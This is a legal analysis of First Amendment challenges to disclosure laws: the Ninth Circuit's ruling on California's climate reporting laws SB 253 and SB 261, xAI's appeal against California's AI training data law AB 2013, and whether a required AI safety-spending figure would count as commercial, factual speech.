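All three judges agreed that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional. The court found that the law made companies share "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject instead of simply providing facts (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

The court identified two kinds of judgment that companies would have to make. They would have to predict uncertain events, including new legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their business models and plans. The court said this would compel "subjective ideological assessments" within a framework the state had chosen.

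The objection to the second kind is reasonable. A company that thinks climate policy is misguided may have no plan to adapt to it, and a form with a space for such a plan implies that a responsible company would have one. The description fits predictions less well. A forecast that flooding could close a warehouse for a month is uncertain but hardly ideological, and insurers make such forecasts every day. A forecast about carbon taxes has a more political subject, though a company can expect a tax without supporting it. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* similarly argued that SB 261 does not force companies to give an opinion on climate change.

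The court held the whole law likely unconstitutional, so it did not preserve a narrower duty to report only physical risks. A new law could require a company to list the sites it has had to close because of floods or fires and what the damage cost. This list would cover past events rather than future risks, which would make it much closer to the emissions figures that the majority accepted.

Once the court had chosen strict scrutiny, California had little chance. The court reasoned that the state had not shown that risk reports would reduce emissions, and that it could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or, if its goal was lower emissions, regulated them directly. Many companies would find emissions limits far more expensive than a report every two years. But the First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech, not from expensive regulation, so a court can treat emissions limits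 as the less restrictive alternative even if they burden companies more overall.

The same reasoning could threaten the predictions that public companies make in ordinary securities filings. But unlike the usual securities rules, SB 261 deals with a single, politically divisive subject, also covers companies that sell no securities to the public, and requires companies to disclose their responses to risks as well as the risks themselves. Those differences may be enough to protect ordinary filings.

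### Judge Bennett's vote and the reactions outside court

Bennett agreed with the result on SB 261 and Scope 3 but would have blocked all of SB 253, including Scope 1 and 2 reporting. WilmerHale records that he concurred in the judgment in part, which judges do when they accept an outcome without adopting all the reasoning behind it.

He disagrees with the majority on Scope 1 and 2, the part of the case that matters most for other disclosure laws. The challengers had offered several arguments for his position. A judge could hold that emissions figures do not propose a transaction and so face strict scrutiny. This is the broadest objection because it would apply to most company-wide statistics. A judge could also accept that the figures are commercial but find California's evidence too weak or its law too broad, which would leave other states free to try again with a better record.

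The split was not purely partisan. Nguyen is an Obama appointee and Bennett a Trump appointee, but George W. Bush appointed Matsumoto, whose vote saved Scope 1 and 2 reporting.

Both sides welcomed part of the result. Daryl Joseffer, who runs the Chamber's litigation arm, called the result an "important victory" that stopped the "most onerous" requirements, and promised to seek permanent injunctions. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, reaffirmed its support for the laws the same day.

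Critics of the ruling focused on what companies will not have to publish. *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026), a headline carried by the environmental journalists' organisation SEJ, introduces a report that the court had protected companies from disclosing their biggest sources of climate pollution. Scope 3 emissions are indeed the largest part of many companies' totals. "Hide" is too strong, though, because every company covered by SB 253 must still publish its direct emissions, and its larger suppliers may have to do the same.

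### How SB 253 could still fall as a whole

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it is not, Morrison Foerster expects an injunction against the entire law. The state would then lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports even though the Ninth Circuit found nothing wrong with them.

Severability is a question of state law. California courts generally ask whether the invalid part is separate in three ways:

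1. Can a court remove its words without making the remaining text incoherent?
2. Can the remaining provisions work on their own?
3. Would the legislature have passed them if it had known that the invalid part would fail?

California has strong answers to the first two. Scope 3 emissions are a separate category with their own starting date, and the legislature planned for a year in which companies would report only Scopes 1 and 2. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling.

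The challengers have a stronger argument on the third question. They can argue that legislators wanted a complete account of each company's emissions and would not have accepted one that omits the largest share. But legislators also wanted investors to have better information and companies to pollute less, and Scope 1 and 2 reports serve both aims on their own. It seems unlikely that legislators would have preferred no law. California should win on severability, though a drafter who expects a challenge would do well to state expressly that each duty is severable.

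### What happens next

The Ninth Circuit reviewed only the refusal of a preliminary injunction. It decided which claims would probably succeed on the evidence so far, and Wright has yet to finally rule on whether either law is constitutional. California can try to fill gaps in its evidence, above all on whether Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and the challengers can dispute the studies behind the 7 to 8 percent figure. Whether a type of report is commercial speech is mainly a legal question, so new evidence will not help either side much on that issue. Wright must follow the Ninth Circuit's answer unless a higher authority changes it.

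Either side could have asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the usual deadline at around November 23. The Dispute Index, which updated its timeline of the case that day, listed no such request, but courts often grant extra time. A party normally has 90 days from the judgment to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which would put the deadline in February 2027, or later if the party asks for a rehearing first.

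The justices may prefer to wait for a final ruling, and they already have PhRMA's petition in the Oregon drug case before them. If they take that case and limit commercial speech to statements that propose a sale, the holding on Scope 1 and 2 emissions could not stand in its present form. California might then have to defend the requirement to report emissions from purchased electricity under the same test that its risk-reporting requirement failed.

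## xAI's challenge to California's training data law

On November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling, the Ninth Circuit heard argument over AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The challenger is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which supports the law, calls the case one of the first federal appellate tests of whether states may require such disclosures from generative AI companies. In March, a district judge had refused to block the law but warned that xAI might eventually win.

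### What developers must post

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites before offering Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) or a substantial update to one. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It sets no minimum size for developers, so it can cover one person who retrains a model and releases it to the public. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal agency.

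The statute requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve listed topics. The right-hand column gives hypothetical answers for a small company that trained a recipe chatbot.

| What the developer must disclose | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public cooking websites and one publisher's archive |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | They teach the model how recipes work |
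| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | 1 to 5 million recipes |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, labelled by cuisine |
| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or are all in the public domain | Some are copyrighted |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | It licensed the archive but not the websites |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes, in readers' comments |
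| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why | It removed spam to improve the answers |
| 10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it still does | 2019 to 2025, now finished |
| 11. When it first used them | March 2025 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data | Yes, for practice questions |

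Ten of these items require the developer to report only what it has and what it did. The second and ninth also require it to state its purposes, a requirement xAI has emphasized.

The law does not explain how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it contains no penalty. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the state attorney general to enforce AB2013 through California's general law against unfair business practices. He noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

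OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI has also posted a similarly broad summary.

### xAI's three claims

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline, and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) starts from the commercial value of the data. A model trained on sources that rivals lack can respond in ways that theirs cannot, so a developer guards the identity of those sources. The motion says AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". It makes three constitutional claims:

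- **Trade secrets.** By forcing xAI to publish its secrets, California would destroy their value without paying for them, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits.
- **Compelled speech.** The law dictates what xAI must say and, in xAI's view, discriminates by viewpoint, so strict scrutiny applies. Even under an easier test, the law would fail because consumers care how a model performs, not about technical details of its data.
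- **Vagueness.** The law does not make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail it requires. Developers will therefore disclose too much to be safe.

All three claims depend on how much detail California can demand. If "public internet data" is enough, xAI reveals no secret and bears almost no burden, but consumers learn very little. If the state can require xAI to name every dataset, the summary becomes more useful to both consumers and rivals. The lack of guidance helps xAI argue that the law is vague, but it makes the alleged loss of trade secrets harder to prove. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's general summaries, xAI would have to show why its own had to reveal more.

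### Why the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech

Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his reasoning on speech and vagueness.

He started from the principle in *Stolfi* that a statement that proposes no sale can still be commercial speech if it gives people information about an actual or potential transaction. He reasoned that information about training data helps people choose among competing AI models and decide whether to trust their answers. He gave the nonpolitical example of someone who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it for that subject.

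xAI argued that the law's real target was political. It quoted a phrase from the legislative record about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and accused California of trying to influence what its models say by regulating what goes into them. Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and appears nowhere in the statute. Some customers may well use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically slanted, but he thought they were entitled to do so. No part of the law lets the state censor a model because of its data.

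That is a good answer to the charge of hidden censorship. The disclosure is also more closely connected to a product here than in the climate case, since the data largely determine what the product can do. Bernal said less about systems that nobody pays for. A company that offers a free version of a commercial chatbot is still looking for customers, but AB 2013 also covers a researcher who puts a model online for nothing in return. That researcher could argue much more plausibly than xAI that the summary does not inform any transaction. xAI brought its speech claim only on its own behalf, so the judge did not have to consider anyone else.

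### Why he chose intermediate scrutiny

Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer* review. But he chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has so rarely applied the more lenient *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising. He relied on *Milavetz* (2010), in which the Court recalled applying intermediate scrutiny to advertisements that were not misleading. He thought AB 2013 was even further from Philip Zauderer's advertisement.

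His reasoning has two problems. The earlier case cited in *Milavetz* concerned restrictions on what lawyers could advertise, whereas AB 2013 requires speech. The Ninth Circuit had also already held in the Berkeley phone case that *Zauderer* review does not depend on preventing deception. A district judge in California must follow that holding even if he doubts the Supreme Court would agree.

The choice between *Zauderer* review and intermediate scrutiny also mattered more than it had in *Stolfi* or the climate case. The Ninth Circuit could leave the question open in those cases because it found that the duties it left in place met, or probably met, intermediate scrutiny, the harder test. Bernal was unsure whether AB 2013 would meet it. A court has to decide which test applies when a law would satisfy *Zauderer* but might fail intermediate scrutiny.

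### The interest California showed, and the judge's warning

California's stated interest was giving consumers information about AI systems. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use facts about training data, and so rejected xAI's suggestion that the law served no substantial interest.

But the judge did not find that California had proved its case. Consumer curiosity is generally not enough to justify a disclosure mandate, and he wrote only that the litigation "may reveal" that the state wanted more than transparency for its own sake. It might also reveal that high-level summaries are of limited use in important decisions, or that the law requires more disclosure than consumers need. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under intermediate scrutiny, but not that it was likely to win.

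This is the least secure part of the ruling. At trial, California would have to prove that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not too broad. In First Amendment cases, the party that bears the burden at trial normally bears it at the injunction stage too. Bernal counted gaps in the evidence against xAI, when they should have counted against the state once xAI had shown that the law compels speech. California could easily have filled some of those gaps, for instance by surveying hospitals or law firms on what they ask before they buy an AI system.

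xAI did little to help itself on the facts. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about its "generalizations and hypotheticals" regarding the industry. He also found that xAI had not shown that the law would expose any trade secrets, according to Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*.

The vagueness claim failed for similar reasons. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" is not very clear by itself, but a precise list follows it. xAI complained that the law defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", yet it used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. It asked whether developers must report on systems they license from others, but did not allege that it had any. xAI's better point was that the list is not exhaustive, so a developer can cover all twelve topics and still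 not know whether it has complied. Bernal replied that the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws with no list of factors at all, which may settle the constitutional question but leaves developers unsure what else they must post.

### Whether commercial speech must propose a sale

xAI appealed, and its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Its main argument is that commercial speech covers only "speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction". A page describing a dataset offers nothing for sale, so on this definition AB 2013 faces strict scrutiny.

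Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for the state with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, noticed that xAI had shortened its quotation. In the mushroom advertising case that xAI cites, the Supreme Court wrote only that commercial speech is "usually defined" in those terms. The correction is fair, but it does not defeat xAI's argument, because other Supreme Court opinions that xAI cites call the proposal of a transaction "the test" for commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit uses a broader test, which its three-judge panels must follow unless the Supreme Court or a larger panel of the circuit's judges changes it. xAI may therefore have been writing partly for the Supreme Court.

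The definition matters to xAI because it sees no natural limit to the alternative. Besides the Rolex and Goldman Sachs examples, its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* in the Oregon drug case gives the examples of a state making a carmaker admit that it thinks a rival's SUV is better, or making a clothing brand publish its annual electricity spending. The carmaker's admission would be an opinion, which the Ninth Circuit's rulings on harmful content already protect. The electricity example seemed far-fetched in March but no longer does, because in November the same court let California collect data on emissions from the electricity that companies buy.

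The same brief argues that the commercial speech tests don't apply when a company is not speaking. That would explain why ingredient labels are lawful, since a label accompanies an offer. But xAI does speak about Grok. California could presumably require the summary on the page where people subscribe, which would interfere with xAI's marketing more than a separate page does. It would be odd if the more intrusive requirement received the easier test, as Judge Srinivasan and the *Stolfi* majority both observed about other disclosures.

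### How the law's supporters answer the rest of xAI's appeal

xAI also tries to distinguish *Stolfi* because Oregon's companies filed their reports with an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes a developer address the public itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that Oregon published those reports too. It could have added that direct disclosure requirements also escape strict scrutiny once the speech proves to be commercial. A more important difference is that Oregon normally keeps trade secrets off its website, and AB 2013 contains no such protection.

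xAI objects that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries, but a legislature would rarely need to compel a statement that a company wanted to make. The group answers that food companies have no economic motive to advertise saturated fat either.

xAI's comparison with *X Corp. v. Bonta* is harder to dismiss. It argues that a developer that has to explain the purpose of its datasets and of any cleaning must reveal opinions, as a platform would by explaining how it treats hate speech. The group replies that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of duplicates and spam. But a developer might remove racist posts, or sources that it considers propaganda, and a statement of its reasons would come close to the content moderation reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

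It mattered to Judge Smith that that law named politically charged categories, but AB 2013 names none. As far as anyone knows, a developer can comply by writing that it removed "low-quality and harmful material." If the court disagreed, it could block the words about purpose in items 2 and 9 and leave the rest, and consumers would lose little.

The group also pointed out that xAI's lawyer, at the February hearing, likened training data to ingredients to argue that they were trade secrets. An ingredient list is a textbook example of a factual disclosure about a product. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a recipe can be secret even when its ingredient list is public. But the comparison suggests that a law might require developers to disclose their sources while letting them keep quantities and methods secret.

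California filed its brief in July, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes it as claiming "an important governmental interest" in transparency. According to Popular AI, the state describes the summaries as factual product disclosures and denies that xAI has identified any particular secret it would have to publish. The state also says the summaries help people compare systems and see where their biases or limitations might come from. Mentioning bias is a little risky for the state, since Bernal rejected xAI's theory of a political motive partly because the statute never mentions bias. But a state can help customers judge bias for themselves without favoring a viewpoint, and AB 2013 does not make developers say whether their data are biased.

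Other supporters tried to supply the reasons Bernal had found missing. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group that joined the coalition, lists public health, privacy and the prevention of child sexual exploitation among the state's interests in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Researchers have found child sexual abuse images in AI training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which two AI policy organisations and several researchers say that undisclosed data can also conceal "benchmark contamination". This happens when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it, so its score overstates its ability. A buyer would want to know about this, but a summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal it.

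Although the Knight Institute at Columbia University exists to defend free speech, it argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for relaxed review of transparency laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. In this view, which echoes *Zauderer*, the First Amendment protects people's access to information as well as a company's right to stay silent.

xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The coalition's answer is that xAI has already posted a summary without any apparent harm to its business. That weakens the case for an urgent injunction, but it does not end the dispute, because the state could still decide that the summary is too thin.

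### The argument in November

Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report cited by Popular AI. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court much the same question. The Ninth Circuit has partly answered it in existing rulings, which require the information to be factual and related to a transaction. In those rulings, the court did not specify how useful a fact must be to a buyer, and AB 2013's open-ended list of topics makes that gap more obvious.

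The court had not published a decision by November 28 and appears not to have published one by early December. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over. Meanwhile, developers must comply with the law.

### How far a ruling would reach AI safety laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling would endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks, and the RAISE Act is similar. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a bipartisan U.S. House bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set training data rules for high-impact models.

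The effect on these laws would depend on the ground of the decision:

| If the Ninth Circuit holds that | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on safety disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| xAI has not yet proved enough | California can keep enforcing it | Very little |
| The summaries are commercial speech under intermediate scrutiny | California needs evidence that they help consumers | States could defend factual items, with evidence |
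| Zauderer review applies | Probably valid | Factual items become safer, but opinions about risk do not |
| The summaries are not commercial speech | xAI probably gets its injunction | Public safety reports would probably face strict scrutiny in the western states |
| The law takes trade secrets or is too vague | California may have to redraft it | Limited, especially for SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets |

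Transformer's headline goes too far. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind the federal courts that hear cases from New York or Illinois, and a three-judge panel cannot simply discard *Stolfi* and the climate ruling. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups in the coalition defending the law, rated xAI's chances as "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences serious enough to mobilise against. The larger danger is that the Supreme Court could adopt xAI's definition, in this case or in the Oregon one. That would affect ordinary environmental and health disclosures as well as AI laws in every state.

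Even if a court upholds every item in AB 2013, it could still strike down parts of SB 53. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose what they put into their models, while the safety frameworks required by SB 53 describe what developers fear their models might do and how they intend to respond. These predictions and plans are closer to the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in November than to a list of data sources.

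Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, raises the more practical concern that intermediate scrutiny gives companies a better chance of winning an early injunction, so disclosure laws could stop and start unpredictably while models become more capable. Bernal's ruling partly supports this because, although California won, the next company to sue over an AI disclosure law can quote Bernal's warning.

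### The Colorado suit

On April 9, 2026, while its California appeal was pending, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the state's AI Act, SB 24-205. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that xAI again relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and that Colorado was still debating changes to the act when xAI sued. The outcome of the suit is unclear.

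xAI has a better speech argument against the Colorado law than against AB 2013 in one respect. To prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring and lending, the Colorado law as enacted in 2024 required developers of those systems to publish a statement on how they manage that risk. To write the statement, a developer has to judge what counts as unfair treatment and how likely its system is to cause it, whereas a developer can describe its data under AB 2013 without taking a position on bias.

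## Whether a safety-spending figure would count as commercial and factual

AB 2013 requires developers to describe the data used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers of the largest models to describe how they guard against disasters, but neither requires them to report how much money, staff or computing power they devote to that work. No court has ruled on a law that does, so anyone asking whether such a figure would count as commercial speech, and as purely factual and uncontroversial, has to infer the answer from cases about drugs, emissions and training data.

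### What developers of the largest models must publish

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It covers frontier models, which the National Law Review describes as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these documents:

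- **A frontier AI framework.** A large developer must publish its approach to testing for dangerous capabilities, deciding whether its precautions are adequate, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft and responding to safety incidents. It must follow the framework, and it must publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change.
- **A transparency report for each new model.** Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
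- **Summaries for the state.** Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these reports.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework.

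New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies much of SB 53 nearly word for word. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners.

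The RAISE Act also lets a new state office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require spending figures without a new statute. But the Act's examples are information about incidents, plans and safety frameworks, so a developer could reasonably argue that a budget report goes beyond what the legislature intended.

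Much of what these laws already require is less factual than a spending figure would be. A developer must judge which capabilities are dangerous before it can describe its threshold for them, whereas a spending figure records what it spent last year. The figure may be less clearly commercial, though, because it covers the whole company, while a transparency report accompanies the release of a particular model.

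### Bills that come near the subject

No US law or bill appears to require AI developers to report safety spending, staff or computing power. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several bills in Congress would require related information:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training, security and evaluation. It uses the total only to decide which developers to cover. A developer enters the top tier if, over 36 months, it has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion.
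- The AUDIT AI Act, which four senators introduced on November 19, would make public companies disclose AI spending, financing and risk. Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, describes a bill aimed mainly at hidden debt and joint ventures.
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, would require information about how developers train, evaluate and monitor large models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
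- A Senate measure from September would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

Some advocates want companies to disclose more about AI systems that carry out AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly disclosures based on "auditable metrics" of human oversight, and the think tank IFP wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks. Staff hours or computing power could serve as such metrics.

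A state that wants its own safety-spending mandate may also lose the chance to enact one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk. That would probably include a duty to report safety spending.

### Three definitions of commercial speech

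Strict scrutiny is the likely starting point for a law that makes a developer publish its safety budget, unless the budget counts as commercial speech. The answer depends on which definition a court uses:

| Definition | What the Ninth Circuit has decided | Inference for a company-wide safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction | Oregon may require cost reports about particular drugs | Poor fit |
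| States facts about a company's own operations that bear on raising capital | California may probably require Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports | Fairly good fit |
| Does no more than propose a transaction | xAI's appeal, which urges this definition, is undecided | Not commercial, except perhaps in an offer of shares |

### Why a company-wide budget differs from Oregon's cost reports

The cost figures Oregon requires help a buyer judge a price increase for one drug. A developer's total safety budget is much less useful to a hospital that subscribes to its chatbot, because the total doesn't explain the price and most of the money may have gone into testing a different model.

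Also, most of the people at risk are not customers. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The hospital's staff are no more likely than anyone else to be among the victims. In this respect, a safety budget is more like the conflict minerals reports than like a drug report or a product warning.

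A state could answer, as Judge Bernal reasoned in the training data case, that a disclosure is commercial if it helps people choose among AI models and decide whether to trust them. Representative Beyer has made a similar argument for the foundation model bill. What a developer spent on testing one model before release would fit this reasoning well, since a customer might trust a thoroughly tested model more. But some safety research, such as work on detecting when models deceive people, benefits every model a company makes. An accountant could divide the cost equally among the models or in proportion to their revenue, but a customer would learn little from either figure.

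Bernal's ruling and *Stolfi* both concern information about products. A court would have to go further than either to treat a company-wide safety budget as commercial speech on the same basis.

### Why the climate ruling fits better

The November climate ruling does not require the disclosure to concern a product. Safety spending is a fact about the developer's own operations. Even a fee paid to an outside testing firm is the developer's own expense, much as a company's Scope 2 emissions include those from the electricity it buys.

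Showing that the figure bears on raising capital takes more argument. Investors might want to know whether a developer is spending enough to avoid an expensive failure. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 90 days, and extend the suspension with a new finding. A developer with one main product could lose most of its revenue during a suspension. Even without the Act, a serious incident could lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

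The comparison with emissions is imperfect, though, because a spending figure doesn't show what the money achieved. An investor can use a company's reported emissions to estimate what a carbon tax would cost it. But one developer may spend $120 million on safety research that fails, while another prevents a disaster for a tenth of that. A skeptical judge could call the connection to investment decisions "too attenuated", as the climate majority did with Scope 3, although those emissions came from other companies rather than the one reporting.

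Private companies are less of a problem here than in the climate case. Few developers could pay for the largest training runs without outside money, so nearly all have investors or lenders who might use the figure.

I expect a court that accepted the climate majority's reasoning would treat a safety budget as commercial speech. I am inferring this from a preliminary ruling about emissions rather than spending, in which only two of the three judges accepted that requiring emissions reports was probably valid. Courts in New York do not have to follow the ruling.

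### What changes when a developer sells shares

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A state defending a safety-spending mandate against a company that has filed can point to an actual share sale rather than a possible one. Buyers will own part of the developer and have an interest in how it spends their money. Even PhRMA, in its petition against Oregon's law, accepts that securities filings are different for this reason. Public companies already report their total research and development expense, so a safety figure would break down a number that investors can see.

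*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that investors lack useful information about AI. It proposes a permanent section on AI strategy, governance and risk in companies' annual reports, with disclosure based on materiality. A materiality standard would strengthen the argument that the information is commercial, because the law would require only what bears on an investment decision.

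Limiting the requirement to material information would also let some companies leave the figure out. A safety budget of $120 million may be important to investors in a specialized AI developer but trivial to investors in a company that earns hundreds of billions from advertising. The larger company might still be underspending on a serious risk, but it would have to judge whether the shortfall was material. A flat duty to report the amount avoids that judgment but has a weaker connection to investors.

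The SEC is unlikely to impose either duty soon. Its investor advisory committee has recommended AI disclosure guidelines based on standard definitions, but Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether they need to "force conformity". Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the Republican-led agency would not act on the recommendation.

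If a developer went public, that would help the SEC defend a spending disclosure as commercial speech more than it would help a state. A safety budget that California required the developer to post on its website would be addressed to everyone, including people not considering buying shares. The majority in the climate case did not see this as an obstacle, but another court might. No court decided in *Iowa v. SEC* whether securities filings themselves are commercial speech.

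### What xAI's definition would mean

Under xAI's definition, a requirement to publish last year's safety budget on a web page would face strict scrutiny, however much investors cared about it. A safety figure in a prospectus, the document in which a company offers its shares, might be an exception because it would accompany an offer. The same figure in an annual report a year later might not qualify, even though people could still buy the shares.

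A developer could also make its safety budget a commercial subject by advertising it. If a company advertises subscriptions by claiming that it spends more on safety than its rivals, a state could probably require it to state what it had counted. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the advertising argument would not apply to a developer that never mentioned its safety budget to customers.

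### How one company can report 3 percent or 10.5 percent

A state that shows the figure is commercial speech must still show that it is purely factual and uncontroversial to get *Zauderer* review. In the Ninth Circuit, a finding that the figure is not purely factual could also mean that it is not commercial speech, because the majority in the climate case treated factual emissions reports as commercial speech but not "value-laden" risk reports.

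Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on research, including $120 million purely on safety, for example on testing whether its models would help someone build a biological weapon. Another $300 million goes to work that serves both safety and capability, such as training models to follow instructions reliably. That training makes a model less likely to do something its user did not want and also makes it a better product.

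| What the law counts as safety spending | Amount | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Only work done purely for safety | $120 million | 3 percent |
| That work, plus half of the dual-purpose work | $270 million | 6.75 percent |
| That work, plus all of the dual-purpose work | $420 million | 10.5 percent |

The percentage also depends on the total used. If the law used something like the FRONTIER Act's broader measure of AI spending, and that came to $8 billion, the same safety work would make up 1.5 or 5.25 percent of it.

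Counting staff or computing power would still require a choice about what counts as safety work. An engineer may write code that both a safety team and a product team use. A computing log can show which team ran a job and for how long, but a single training run may teach a model both to write better software and to refuse dangerous requests.

### The argument that a defined share is a fact

Once the law specifies what to count, calculating the figure is mostly record-keeping and arithmetic. If the law counts only work done purely for safety, the developer reports 3 percent, and an auditor can check that figure against payrolls, invoices and project records. In financial reporting, companies report research expense and executive pay as facts, even though both depend on similar definitions. In the climate case, Scope 1 and 2 emissions were factual even though the boundaries between the scopes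 are a convention.

Sokhansanj and Arnold give this side some support. They advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments and to connect disclosures, where possible, to AI products or how companies develop them. They do not discuss spending figures, but a figure for last year's spending on a defined set of activities seems to satisfy both recommendations.

A safety-spending figure can be checked only if someone has access to the records. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits of large developers from 2030, according to the bill's history on CalMatters, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. Neither text calls for an auditor to verify a safety budget, so a new mandate would need its own provisions for verification.

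### The argument that the share is the state's opinion

Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn legislators not to make businesses adopt "the government's framing of contested issues", and a developer could quote that warning against a safety-spending mandate. People who work on AI disagree about what counts as safety work. One researcher may consider training models to follow instructions essential to safety, another may consider it product development, and a third may think it adds to the danger by making powerful models useful sooner. A law that excludes this training from safety spending rejects the first view, and a developer that holds that view would have to publish 3 percent when its own figure is 10.5 percent.

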